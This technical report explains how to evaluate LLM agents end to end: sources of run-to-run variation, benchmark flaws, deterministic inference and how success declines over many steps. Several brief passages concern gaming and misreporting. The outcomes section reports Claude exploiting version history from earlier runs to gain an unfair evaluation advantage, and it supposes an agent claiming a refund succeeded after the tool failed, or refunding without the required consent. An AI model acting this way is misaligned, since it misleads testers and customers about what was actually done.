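# Evaluating LLM agents end to end: non-determinism, long action sequences and whole-task measurement

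## What an LLM agent is and what an end-to-end evaluation does

An LLM agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching a database, editing files, running commands or sending messages. An agent works through a task in several steps, and the result of each step becomes part of the input to the next, whereas a plain chatbot answers a question with one piece of text. Companies use agents to fix bugs, handle customer requests and do research on the web. An end-to-end evaluation gives an agent a whole task, lets it run until it stops, and scores the result.

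Testers can also examine an agent's parts separately, such as the model's answer to one prompt. That is simpler, and it was the main method for earlier language models, according to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Because of how an agent works, good results on the parts may not carry over to the whole agent.

### From one call to a loop

A call is one request to a language model and the output it returns. The model receives a text, its context, as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software that runs the model draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text. The model then calculates a new distribution, and so on until the output ends. The probability of a complete output is therefore a product:

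P(output | context) = P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × P(t₃ | context, t₁, t₂) × …

A different draw at t₁ can change every factor after it. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which should remove all randomness, but in practice small numerical differences in the computation reintroduce some.

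The model only produces text. The scaffold, which many sources call the "harness", is the software that turns the model into an agent. It supplies instructions and tool descriptions, calls the model, and carries out the actions specified in the model's outputs. When an output contains a tool call, which is a function name and its arguments in a fixed format, the scaffold executes the function and adds the result to the context. The environment is everything the agent acts on, including files, databases, websites, and the people or simulated people it exchanges messages with.

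Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the loop down formally. At step k the model receives a context Cₖ that holds all earlier messages, and generates a response Gₖ. The environment returns a response Rₖ. The next context is then

Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ⊕ Gₖ ⊕ Rₖ

where ⊕ means joining texts end to end. The full record, C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ and onward to the last response, is the trajectory. This version covers only scaffolds that never delete anything, and many scaffolds in commercial use shorten or summarise old messages to save space. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the field, describes a more elaborate loop in which the agent also retrieves stored notes and a separate check validates each proposed action before the scaffold executes it. In all these variants earlier outputs help to determine later inputs.

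In this report, an agent is a model and a scaffold working together, so the same model in a different scaffold is a different agent. This is the more common usage, but Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page uses "agent" for the scaffold alone and reports each score for a combination of model and "agent".

### A refund request, call by call

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for customer service. A customer, Dana, writes that her new kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back. The scaffold has put the shop's rules into the context. The agent may refund a damaged item within 30 days of delivery, but it must refund only that item, send the money to the original card, and get the customer's agreement to the amount first. Dana has bought two kettles from the shop, one last year (order 3960) and one this month (order 4417).

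A successful run takes five calls.

| Call | Output of the model | Response of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool call: search for orders under Dana's email address | Orders 3960 and 4417, each with a kettle |
| 2 | Tool call: open order 4417 | Delivered nine days ago; kettle $40, mugs $25; details of the card |
| 3 | Message offering $40 back to the card and asking for agreement | Dana agrees |
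| 4 | Tool call: refund $40 for the kettle in order 4417 | Refund recorded |
| 5 | Message telling Dana that the refund is complete | Dana ends the conversation |

The context for call 1 contains the rules, the tool descriptions and Dana's complaint. By call 4 it also contains the search results, the order record, the offer and Dana's reply. This added material did not exist when the run began, and the model's earlier outputs determined much of it. If call 2 had opened the other order, call 3 would have started from a different delivery date.

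### Outcomes and graders

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. Its outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends. For Dana's request, the correct outcome is one new entry in the shop's database, recording a $40 refund to the original card for the kettle in order 4417, with everything else unchanged.

Now suppose that call 4 names a card that is not in Dana's profile, so the refund tool returns an error. This is a realistic mistake, and the tools in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, return "payment not found" when it happens. A good agent would look up the card and try again, but nothing in the loop prevents call 5 from producing the same sentence as in the successful run. The conversation would then end with the word "refunded", even though the database contains no refund and Dana has not received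 the $40.

For this reason, graders check the outcome of an agent's work instead of relying on its final message. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) recommend testing an email agent by reading the log of a mock mail server instead of asking the model whether it sent the message.

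A grader is the code, model or person that turns an outcome or a trajectory into a score. Code is enough to grade the refund, since a short program can compare the final database with the intended one. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on the design of agent benchmarks, argues for such a comparison because the agent, the user and the environment jointly shape each trajectory. Two successful conversations with Dana might share hardly a sentence and still leave the database in the same state.

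Comparing only final states can miss broken rules, a limitation Yao and colleagues acknowledge in their own benchmark. An agent that skips call 3 and issues the refund without asking Dana breaks the shop's rules but still leaves the database in the correct final state, so it passes. Anthropic sketches a fuller grading scheme for a refund task: a check that the refund went through, a list of required tool calls that includes verifying the customer's identity, a limit on the number of turns, and a second model that rates the agent's tone and explanations. Such a scheme catches more failures, but it also adds rules that a good run could violate.

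The tester also has to restore the environment to a known state before each run, because changes left over from earlier runs can distort the result. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history from earlier runs. In the shop, a refund left over from the previous run could make a failed run look successful, or prevent the agent from issuing the refund it was supposed to issue.

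A component test, by contrast, checks one call, tool or module on inputs that the tester chooses. The tester might write a context in which order 4417 is open and Dana has already agreed, and check that the model outputs a refund of $40. Or the tester might leave out the model and check that the refund tool rejects an unknown card. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard is a public benchmark that tests the model, measuring whether it generates the right function calls. Yao and colleagues object that in such tests the user supplies all the needed information at the outset. In an actual run, call 4 has to work with whatever the first three calls and Dana have put into the context.

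### Four common benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from public Python projects. The agent receives the code and a bug report or feature request, and has to edit the code to pass tests that the agent cannot read. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), some of these tests check the fix and others check that nothing else has broken.

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, such as building a Linux kernel from its source code. Each task has an instruction, an isolated computing environment, a reference solution and a set of tests. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, released a harder and better checked edition, partly because some older tasks were unstable. For example, a solution to a task about downloading a YouTube video could work one day and fail the next. The benchmark now changes continuously.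 According to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, version 2.0 had 89 tasks and version 4.0, from August 2026, has 66, so a score means little without its version number.

τ-bench is the closest to Dana's case. An agent serves a shop or an airline while a second language model plays the customer, and the grader compares the final database with the intended one and checks that the replies contain the required information.

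*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 466 questions that call for web browsing, reading files and other tool use. One asks for the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial listed on a US government website. Each question has one short correct answer, and the grader checks for a near-exact match. The agent's answer is the product of the task, so there is no database to inspect.

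All of these benchmarks have flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the problem description had material flaws. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory, and it has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* criticises τ-bench for counting empty responses as successes. These flaws matter a great deal when measuring how capable an agent is, but less in studies that run one agent many times on the same tasks, because they stay constant from run to run. If anything, they hide variation, because an agent fails a task with an impossible test every time and tends to pass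 a memorised one every time.

### pass@1

The usual headline score is pass@1, the probability that a single run solves a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, then over n tasks

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

A tester can't observe pᵢ directly, but can estimate it by running each task ten times and taking the fraction of runs that succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues note that most papers use only one run per task, and these papers report the share of tasks the agent solved in that run. If an agent handles Dana's request correctly 70% of the time, the task then adds either 1 or 0 to the total.

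The best defence of running each task only once is that these errors partly cancel over many tasks. The other is cost, which *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper on an early and influential coding agent, gives as the reason for its mostly single-run results. In six runs of the paper's main configuration on a smaller version of SWE-bench, the agent solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks, though which tasks it solved changed considerably. Bjarnason and colleagues found a larger spread when they ran twelve configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of a single configuration differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. One run per task can therefore separate a weak agent from a strong one, but it is a poor basis for claiming a two-point improvement.

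The standard command in Terminal-Bench's instructions runs each task five times. Repeated runs let a tester calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

### Three claims to examine

Good single calls do not guarantee a good run. For example, call 2 might open order 3960, last year's kettle, which was delivered far outside the 30 days. Call 3 would then explain the rule to Dana and decline the refund, politely and, given that record, correctly. A component test of call 3 on this context would pass it, but Dana would not get the refund she is owed. A run can also succeed despite a faulty tool call, if the tool returns an error and the next call repairs it. Component tests can therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic about the whole run. How far off they are has to be measured, and for some agents they may be quite a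 good guide.

Repeated runs of the same task can produce different results. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in real business software, one model scored zero on a task in one run and completed a whole stage of it in another before stalling. Runs on GAIA can also differ because of changes outside the model, since agents retrieve live web pages, as *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out.

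Longer tasks plausibly make both problems harder to measure. Runs can diverge at many more points in a task of two hundred calls than in Dana's task of five, and the agent can encounter far more contexts than a tester could write component tests for. Each run also costs more, so testers can afford fewer of them. *SaaS-Bench* reports the highest variance on complex tasks that involve several applications and attributes this to early differences that compound. Bjarnason and colleagues expect the same of longer tasks, but their experiments did not vary task length itself. Differences may not always grow, because a longer run also gives an agent more chances to notice a mistake, such as opening the wrong order.

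## Why identical runs differ

If a tester runs the shop's agent on Dana's request twice, with the same model, scaffold, rules and starting database, the conversations will usually differ and the outcomes may differ too. This variation between runs with identical specified inputs and settings is called non-determinism. It comes partly from random draws that the tester could in principle control, and partly from conditions that are not among the settings, such as how busy the model provider's servers are.

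### Sampling temperature

The most familiar cause is the random draw of each token. Before the draw, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the logits into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(zₜ / T) / Σₛ exp(zₛ / T)

Here zₜ is the logit of token t, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If only two tokens have a realistic chance, with logits 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. As T falls towards 0, that probability rises towards 100%. The formula is undefined at exactly 0, so the software takes the top token instead of drawing one at random.

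At ordinary sampling temperatures, two runs almost never produce the same long output. If they have a 99% chance of drawing the same token at each position, the chance that they match for 500 tokens in a row is below 1%. Most of the differences are harmless, as when one run offers a customer "$40 back" and another offers "a refund of $40".

Testers often set the temperature to 0 to make runs repeatable, but the setting does not always reach the model. Until May 2026, Agno, a framework for building agents, dropped an explicit 0 for Claude models because its code treated 0 as "not set". The calls then ran at a default near 1, according to Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports a temperature setting. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, a request that includes one still succeeds,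 but the setting has no effect.

### Rounding and the order of addition

When the setting does reach the model, temperature 0 removes only the random sampling of tokens. The logits can still change between runs because of differences in rounding.

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add eight numbers: 100 and seven copies of 0.4. The exact total is 102.8.

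- If one processor core adds them from left to right, it first gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. The same thing happens with every further 0.4, and the total is 100.
- If two cores take four numbers each, the first core again ends at 100. The second adds four copies of 0.4 and gets 1.6, with no rounding. Adding the two results gives 101.6, which rounds to 102.

Suppose this total is the logit of the token "refund", and the token "replace" has a logit of 101. At temperature 0, the software outputs "replace" in the first case and "refund" in the second, even though the model and the text are the same. Actual rounding errors are usually far smaller, so the output switches only when two tokens have nearly equal logits.

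*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, traces changes in the order of addition between runs to batching. For language models, it rejects the common explanation that the order changes because the many parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times gives exactly the same bits each time, and the operations that produce a model's output normally don't depend on which core finishes first. Batching causes the variation through the following steps.

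1. The agent's call reaches a server that is also receiving calls from other users. The server processes the waiting calls together, as a batch, because this makes better use of the GPU.
2. The size of the batch depends on the load at that moment. In a large batch, each core can do a whole sum by itself. In a small one some cores would be idle, so the kernel (the GPU program for one operation, such as a matrix multiplication) splits each sum among several cores.
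3. The split changes the order of the additions, and with it the rounding.
4. The small differences pass through the model's layers and reach the logits.
5. If the two leading tokens are nearly tied, their order can switch. The other token then becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

The server is deterministic in a narrow sense, since it would produce the same outputs if it received the same complete set of calls and processed them in the same way. But a tester controls only some of those calls, so outputs can differ between identical runs. Processors other than GPUs have the same problem if their kernels' results depend on the batch.

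Thinking Machines Lab sampled 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. The completions, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 different versions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Later splits produced the rest of the 80 versions.

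Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured the same effect on ordinary chat requests. They ran 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then again on a server under load, with 512 output tokens each. Outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched completely. After the first differing token, most pairs differed again almost immediately. This token-by-token comparison overstates how much the meaning changed, because one extra word shifts every later position. Comparing the final answers to short problems is more forgiving. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the server's load and found that a model's answers changed on 33 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, or 2.5%.

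An agent sends a long context with every call, most of it unchanged since the last one, and servers save work by keeping the intermediate results for the part they have already processed. Server load, which affects batch size, also affects whether those results are still in memory when the next call arrives. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared logits computed from such a cache with logits computed from scratch. In the standard mode of vLLM, a widely used open-source server program, the two were identical in 3 of 14 comparisons on a Llama model. The number of GPUs that share a model also affects the order of addition (*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, 2026), so two providers can return different outputs from the same downloaded model.

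### Batch-invariant inference and its cost

The remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch. Attention, in which each token draws on the earlier ones, is the hardest case because the sum runs over the whole context. For a context of 1,000 tokens, an ordinary kernel might split the sum into four pieces of 250 tokens to occupy four cores, and into a different number of pieces at another load. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixed the piece size at 256 tokens, so a 1,000-token context is always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical.

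Batch-invariant inference is slower. In a test of 1,000 short outputs from an 8-billion-parameter model, vLLM took 26 seconds in its standard mode and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds.

SGLang, another open-source server program, added a deterministic mode within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. vLLM followed with its own mode, which was still in beta in November 2026, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. Both modes are off by default. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for its V4 model, and *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026) describes them as vital for debugging and for consistency in the later stages of training.

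Much of the demand for reproducible inference comes from reinforcement learning, in which one program runs the model to generate attempts and another adjusts the model according to the results. If the two programs round differently, the training program works with slightly wrong probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab saw a training run collapse when it did not correct for this. Evaluation also benefits from reproducible inference, but so far it has mostly been a secondary reason to work on it.

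Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that deterministic inference was "largely confined to debugging and verification", and LMSYS recommends its own deterministic mode primarily for those uses. One reason is that a single deterministic request can slow down all the others. When Gond and colleagues ran eleven simultaneous requests, only one of which needed deterministic output, SGLang's throughput fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. *CoRun* (2026) reports measured throughput losses of up to 74%. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of the two programs took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard modes, depending on the model and the traffic. Their own method took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. If it works as well elsewhere, speed may soon stop being a good reason to do without determinism.

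Existing deterministic modes also have gaps. Qin and colleagues tested four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang. On a Llama model, three of the four passed every comparison, but on Gemma 3 all four produced mismatches in every category, including changes of batch. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of validated models, so the result partly shows the need to check that list. The documentation of verl, a reinforcement learning library, says its full determinism works only for a single exchange, not for agents that take several turns (verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*).

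Customers of a commercial model usually can't choose the kernels. The closest control they have had is a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises only a "best effort" and states that determinism is not guaranteed. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers the OpenAI models Microsoft hosts, states that some variation is not uncommon even with the same seed and server configuration. The seed option may be disappearing. According to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, the company has deprecated the seed in its older interface and left it out of the newer one.

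### Unannounced model updates

A provider can also change the model, or the system that runs it, between two runs. Each OpenAI response includes a "fingerprint" that identifies the server configuration, and OpenAI tells developers in its guide to expect the numerical configuration to change a few times a year. A tester who stores the fingerprints can at least tell afterwards when two sets of runs came from different configurations.

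Without such a record, it is hard to tell a changed model from bad luck. In April 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* reported weeks of complaints that Claude Opus 4.6 had quietly become worse. One came from a senior director at the chip company AMD, who wrote that nobody could trust it with complex engineering any more. Anthropic denied making any changes to redirect computing power to other projects, but this leaves open whether something had changed for another reason. The complaints can't settle the question either, because a user can't easily tell three unlucky runs in a row from a changed model. A better test is to repeat a fixed set of tasks every week and check whether the score changes by more than it does between two runs on the same day.

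Changes to defaults have a similar effect. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it also changed the default level of reasoning in Claude Code, its coding agent. Someone who had never set that level themselves would have got a different agent from the same command.

### Tools, websites and clocks

The environment also adds variation. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list slow responses, rate limits and unstable answers from outside services. They also list the evaluation software, which determines how often to retry a failed request and how long to wait. In their experiments, they stopped any query that ran longer than 120 seconds and counted it as wrong, so slow responses from a search provider could lower an agent's score. They note that benchmarks rarely measure these sources separately.

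Clocks can cause errors that are easy to overlook. Suppose the test database for Dana's case fixes the delivery date of order 4417 at nine days before the tester wrote the task, but the agent reads the current date from the server. For the next three weeks, the correct outcome is a refund. After that, the order is past the 30-day limit, and an agent that applies the rules correctly will refuse the refund. The grader still checks for a refund, so it will mark every such run as a failure.

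Testers can prevent much of this by supplying the whole environment themselves. *SaaS-Bench* runs its 23 business applications in isolated containers, locks the software versions, configuration files and starting data, and resets the environment before every task. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, since a real agent has to cope with slow servers and changing web pages. Testers also can't freeze a task that depends on the live web without turning it into a different task.

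### Simulated users and model-based graders

The language model that plays the customer in τ-bench also samples its tokens, so the customer may reply differently in each run even if the agent's outputs are the same up to that point. When the agent offers $40 back, the simulated customer Dana may write "Yes, please" in one run. In another, she may ask whether she can also return the mugs, which gives the agent another request to handle and another chance to break a rule. A script with fixed replies would remove this variation, but the test would stop measuring anything useful once a reply didn't fit what the agent had written, for example if the agent asked for a photo of the kettle and the script answered "Yes, please".

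A model-based grader can add variation after the run is over. Mustahsan and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to compare answers with the correct ones, and *SaaS-Bench* uses a model to judge output that fixed rules can't check reliably, such as the quality of a report. Such a grader may grade the same trajectory as a pass one time and a failure another. This source of variation is easier to isolate than the others because a tester can grade one stored trajectory repeatedly without running the agent again.

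### Twelve configurations, ten runs each

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest direct measurement cited here of how much these causes together affect an agent's score. They ran twelve coding-agent configurations, combining three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. This produced 60,000 trajectories with 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per trajectory.

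The models were Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for use in coding agents; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. The two scaffolds were nano-agent, the researchers' own minimal design, and R2E-Gym, which has more features and had been used to train DeepSWE-preview. The researchers ran the two Qwen-based models on their own GPUs and accessed Devstral-2 through Mistral's service, so a fault in a single installation is unlikely to explain the results.

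The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the score over ten runs, both in percentage points. The first score column uses the temperature each model's developers suggest.

| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
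| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

These deviations account for the gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst runs. For instance, Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4% on R2E-Gym at its suggested temperature, so a change with no effect could look like a five-point improvement.

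Scores were not visibly more stable at temperature 0. Their standard deviation was the same in two of the six pairs and higher in the other four. Bjarnason and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, but an estimate from ten runs is rough, and a difference such as 0.7 against 1.2 could be chance. They attribute the remaining variation to the inference software and the environment, but their design does not separate the two. Doing so would require repeating the experiment with batch-invariant kernels.

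The stability of the total also hides how much changes underneath. If the tasks succeed or fail independently of one another, the variance of a run's score is

Var(score) = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)] / n²

where pᵢ is again the agent's probability of solving task i. With 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points means that pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is about 0.11 on average. Two runs disagree about a task with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so they would give different results on about 22% of the tasks, or roughly 110 of the 500. The total moves by only a point or two because most of the gains and losses cancel. The researchers' figures for several attempts at each task (pass@5 and pass^5) also show large differences within single tasks.

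All three models are open-weight and below the frontier, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger agents. The product pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is largest when an agent solves a task half the time and is zero when it always succeeds or always fails. An agent that solves nearly everything in SWE-bench Verified would therefore have steadier scores on that benchmark, but its scores might vary just as much on a harder one.

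### Where the runs part

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of trajectories to find the first token at which they differ, counting from the end of the shared instructions. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B on the same scaffold, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. Temperature 0 delays the split, but at all these settings it happens very early, typically within the first 1% of the trajectory.

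Qwen3-32B, running on nano-agent at temperature 0, attempted the same task twice in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The agent had to add a method to Django's Paginator class, which divides a long list into pages, so that programmers could loop over the pages directly. Both runs produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, the first run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code."

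The two phrases mean almost the same thing, but the first tool calls were different. In the first run, the agent correctly guessed the name of the file and searched only there, but it then inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax, and the task failed. In the second run, the agent searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code, found the right place and solved the task.

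Bjarnason and colleagues describe this as a cascade, in which a small early difference leads to a different strategy and finally to the opposite outcome. That is plausible, and the narrower search could well have led to the careless edit. But one pair can't show how much of the difference in outcome came from token 94, because the runs had many later opportunities to diverge. Finding out would require restarting the agent many times from each version of token 94 and comparing the success rates. If the rates were similar, the phrase at token 94 would have been only the first visible difference, and a later one would have caused the failure. The early medians don't show which differences affect the outcome either, because a harmless synonym counts as a split just as a wrong file does. They do show that runs soon diverge, so exact repetition is unlikely.

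### Repeatable and representative

Suppose every technical cause of variation is controlled. The model runs on batch-invariant kernels at temperature 0, the environment is frozen, and the simulated customer always gives the same replies to the same messages. Dana's request then leads to the same trajectory every time, so a developer can reproduce a failure and check a repair.

Deterministic inference makes an agent repeat the same trajectory when it gets the same wording, but this does not make that trajectory representative of what the agent will do for customers, because a trivial change of wording can lead to a different one. A customer might write "My new kettle arrived cracked", the same sentence without the capital letter, or "The kettle I just bought was cracked when I opened the box". Each version gives the model a different context and so slightly different logits, which may change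 which of two nearly tied tokens it picks early in the run. Bjarnason and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation, letter case or the order of examples substantially shifted the performance of language models.

If an agent would succeed on 70% of the ways customers phrase a request, a deterministic test of a single phrasing will still either pass every time or fail every time. Repeating the test adds no information after the first run, even though ten passes out of ten can look like perfect reliability.

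The same problem affects comparisons. Suppose a developer rewrites one sentence of an agent's instructions, and its benchmark score under deterministic inference rises from 31% to 33%. Repeating the two runs would give exactly the same scores. But the new sentence changes the context of every task, so each run may follow a new trajectory, and the two-point gain could be due to chance, like the difference between two runs of an unchanged agent without deterministic inference. An irrelevant edit, such as an extra blank line, might have raised the score just as much.

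Setting the temperature to 0 for repeatability can even make a test less representative, because an agent may perform much worse than it does at the temperature its developers suggest. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks on nano-agent at its suggested temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. On R2E-Gym, the same change lowered its score from 34.4% to 19.2%.

A tester can get runs that are both varied and reproducible. In SGLang, the same seed reproduces a response and different seeds give different responses, even at temperatures above 0 (SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*). A tester who runs the agent with ten different seeds and records them gets ten separate samples and can reproduce any of them later. These samples show how the agent varies on one phrasing of Dana's complaint. To learn how it handles other customers, the tester also has to vary the complaint.

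## How success changes with the number of steps

Dana's refund takes five tool calls, while the coding runs of Bjarnason and colleagues averaged about 31. An agent that rarely makes a mistake in a single call can still fail many long tasks, because each call is another chance to go wrong. A simple formula describes this effect, and much of the disagreement about long tasks is about how well its assumptions hold.

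### The basic formula

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p (its step accuracy), and one wrong step ruins the run. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting all of them right is

P(success) = pⁿ

With a step accuracy of 0.99, the agent completes Dana's five-call refund 95% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

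| Step accuracy | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which half the runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | under 0.01% | practically 0 | about 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | about 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 693 steps |

The last column solves pⁿ = 0.5, which gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a single-step test, but it lets an agent complete about ten times as many steps with a 50% chance of success. The length of task an agent can complete could therefore keep doubling even as the gains in step accuracy shrink.

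The formula assumes that every step of every task is equally hard, from the first to the hundredth, and that the agent can't undo a mistake. Relaxing these assumptions can greatly raise or lower the predicted success rate.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Suppose the agent never errs on half of its tasks and has a step accuracy of 0.98 on the other half. Its average step accuracy is still 0.99. At 100 steps, the agent completes all the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, or 57% overall, while the formula with p = 0.99 predicts 37%. At 500 steps, it still completes half of all tasks, while the formula predicts less than 1%.

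Whenever tasks differ in step accuracy, the average of pⁿ is higher than the nth power of the average p, so putting the average step accuracy into the formula gives a forecast that is too low. Differences between the steps of a single task make the forecast too high. For example, an agent that always gets 99 steps right and always fails the remaining one has an average step accuracy of 0.99 but never completes the task.

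Mixing easy and hard tasks also makes the agent seem to become more reliable as a run goes on, even though its reliability on each task stays the same. On the first step, 1% of all runs go wrong. After 100 steps, most of the runs on hard tasks have already failed, and 88% of the runs still free of errors are on easy tasks, so only 0.23% of the surviving runs go wrong on the next step.

### Repairing mistakes

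Agents can often fix what they got wrong, as when a refund tool rejects an unknown card and the agent looks up the right one. Suppose that an agent on course makes a mistake with probability 0.01 per step, and that an agent off course gets back on course with probability 0.2 per step. If xₜ is the chance of being on course after t steps, then

xₜ₊₁ = 0.99 xₜ + 0.2 (1 − xₜ)

The value of x settles where the two flows balance, at 0.2 / 0.21, or about 95%. If the agent starts on course, x comes within one percentage point of that value after seven steps and stays there, so the agent is about as likely to be on course after 10,000 steps as after 100.

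The result depends heavily on the repair rate. If the rate is 0.02 instead of 0.2, the long-run figure is 67%. The result also assumes that every mistake is reversible. If each step has a separate 0.1% chance of a mistake the agent can't undo, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, the chance of avoiding such mistakes for 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and success again declines exponentially with the number of steps. For very long tasks, a few irreversible mistakes can therefore matter more than many reversible ones.

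An agent also has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. A rejected card produces an error message, but if the agent opens last year's order for Dana by mistake, the environment returns a valid record with no sign that it is the wrong one.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. The classic analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell considered a learner that errs with a small probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. One mistake may put the learner in a situation the expert never encountered, as when a self-driving car drifts half off the road. Its training didn't cover that situation, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong.

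Over T steps, a mistake on the first step then costs T wrong steps, a mistake on the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected total is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε T (T + 1) / 2

which grows with the square of T. With ε = 0.001, the limit is about 5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and about 20 in a task of 200. If each mistake affected only its own step, the totals would be 0.1 and 0.2.

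The square applies to the number of wrong steps, and the chance of a run with no mistakes is still (1 − ε)ᵀ. The squared growth is also a worst case, which a learner that can recover will not reach. The result matters for testing because component tests measure numbers like ε. A tester who writes a clean context for each test puts the agent in the expert's situations, and the agent may do much worse in the situations its own mistakes create.

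Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models have this weakness. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B answering without intermediate reasoning, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If its step accuracy had been constant, that decline would imply an accuracy of about 95.5%, well below what the model achieved at the start.

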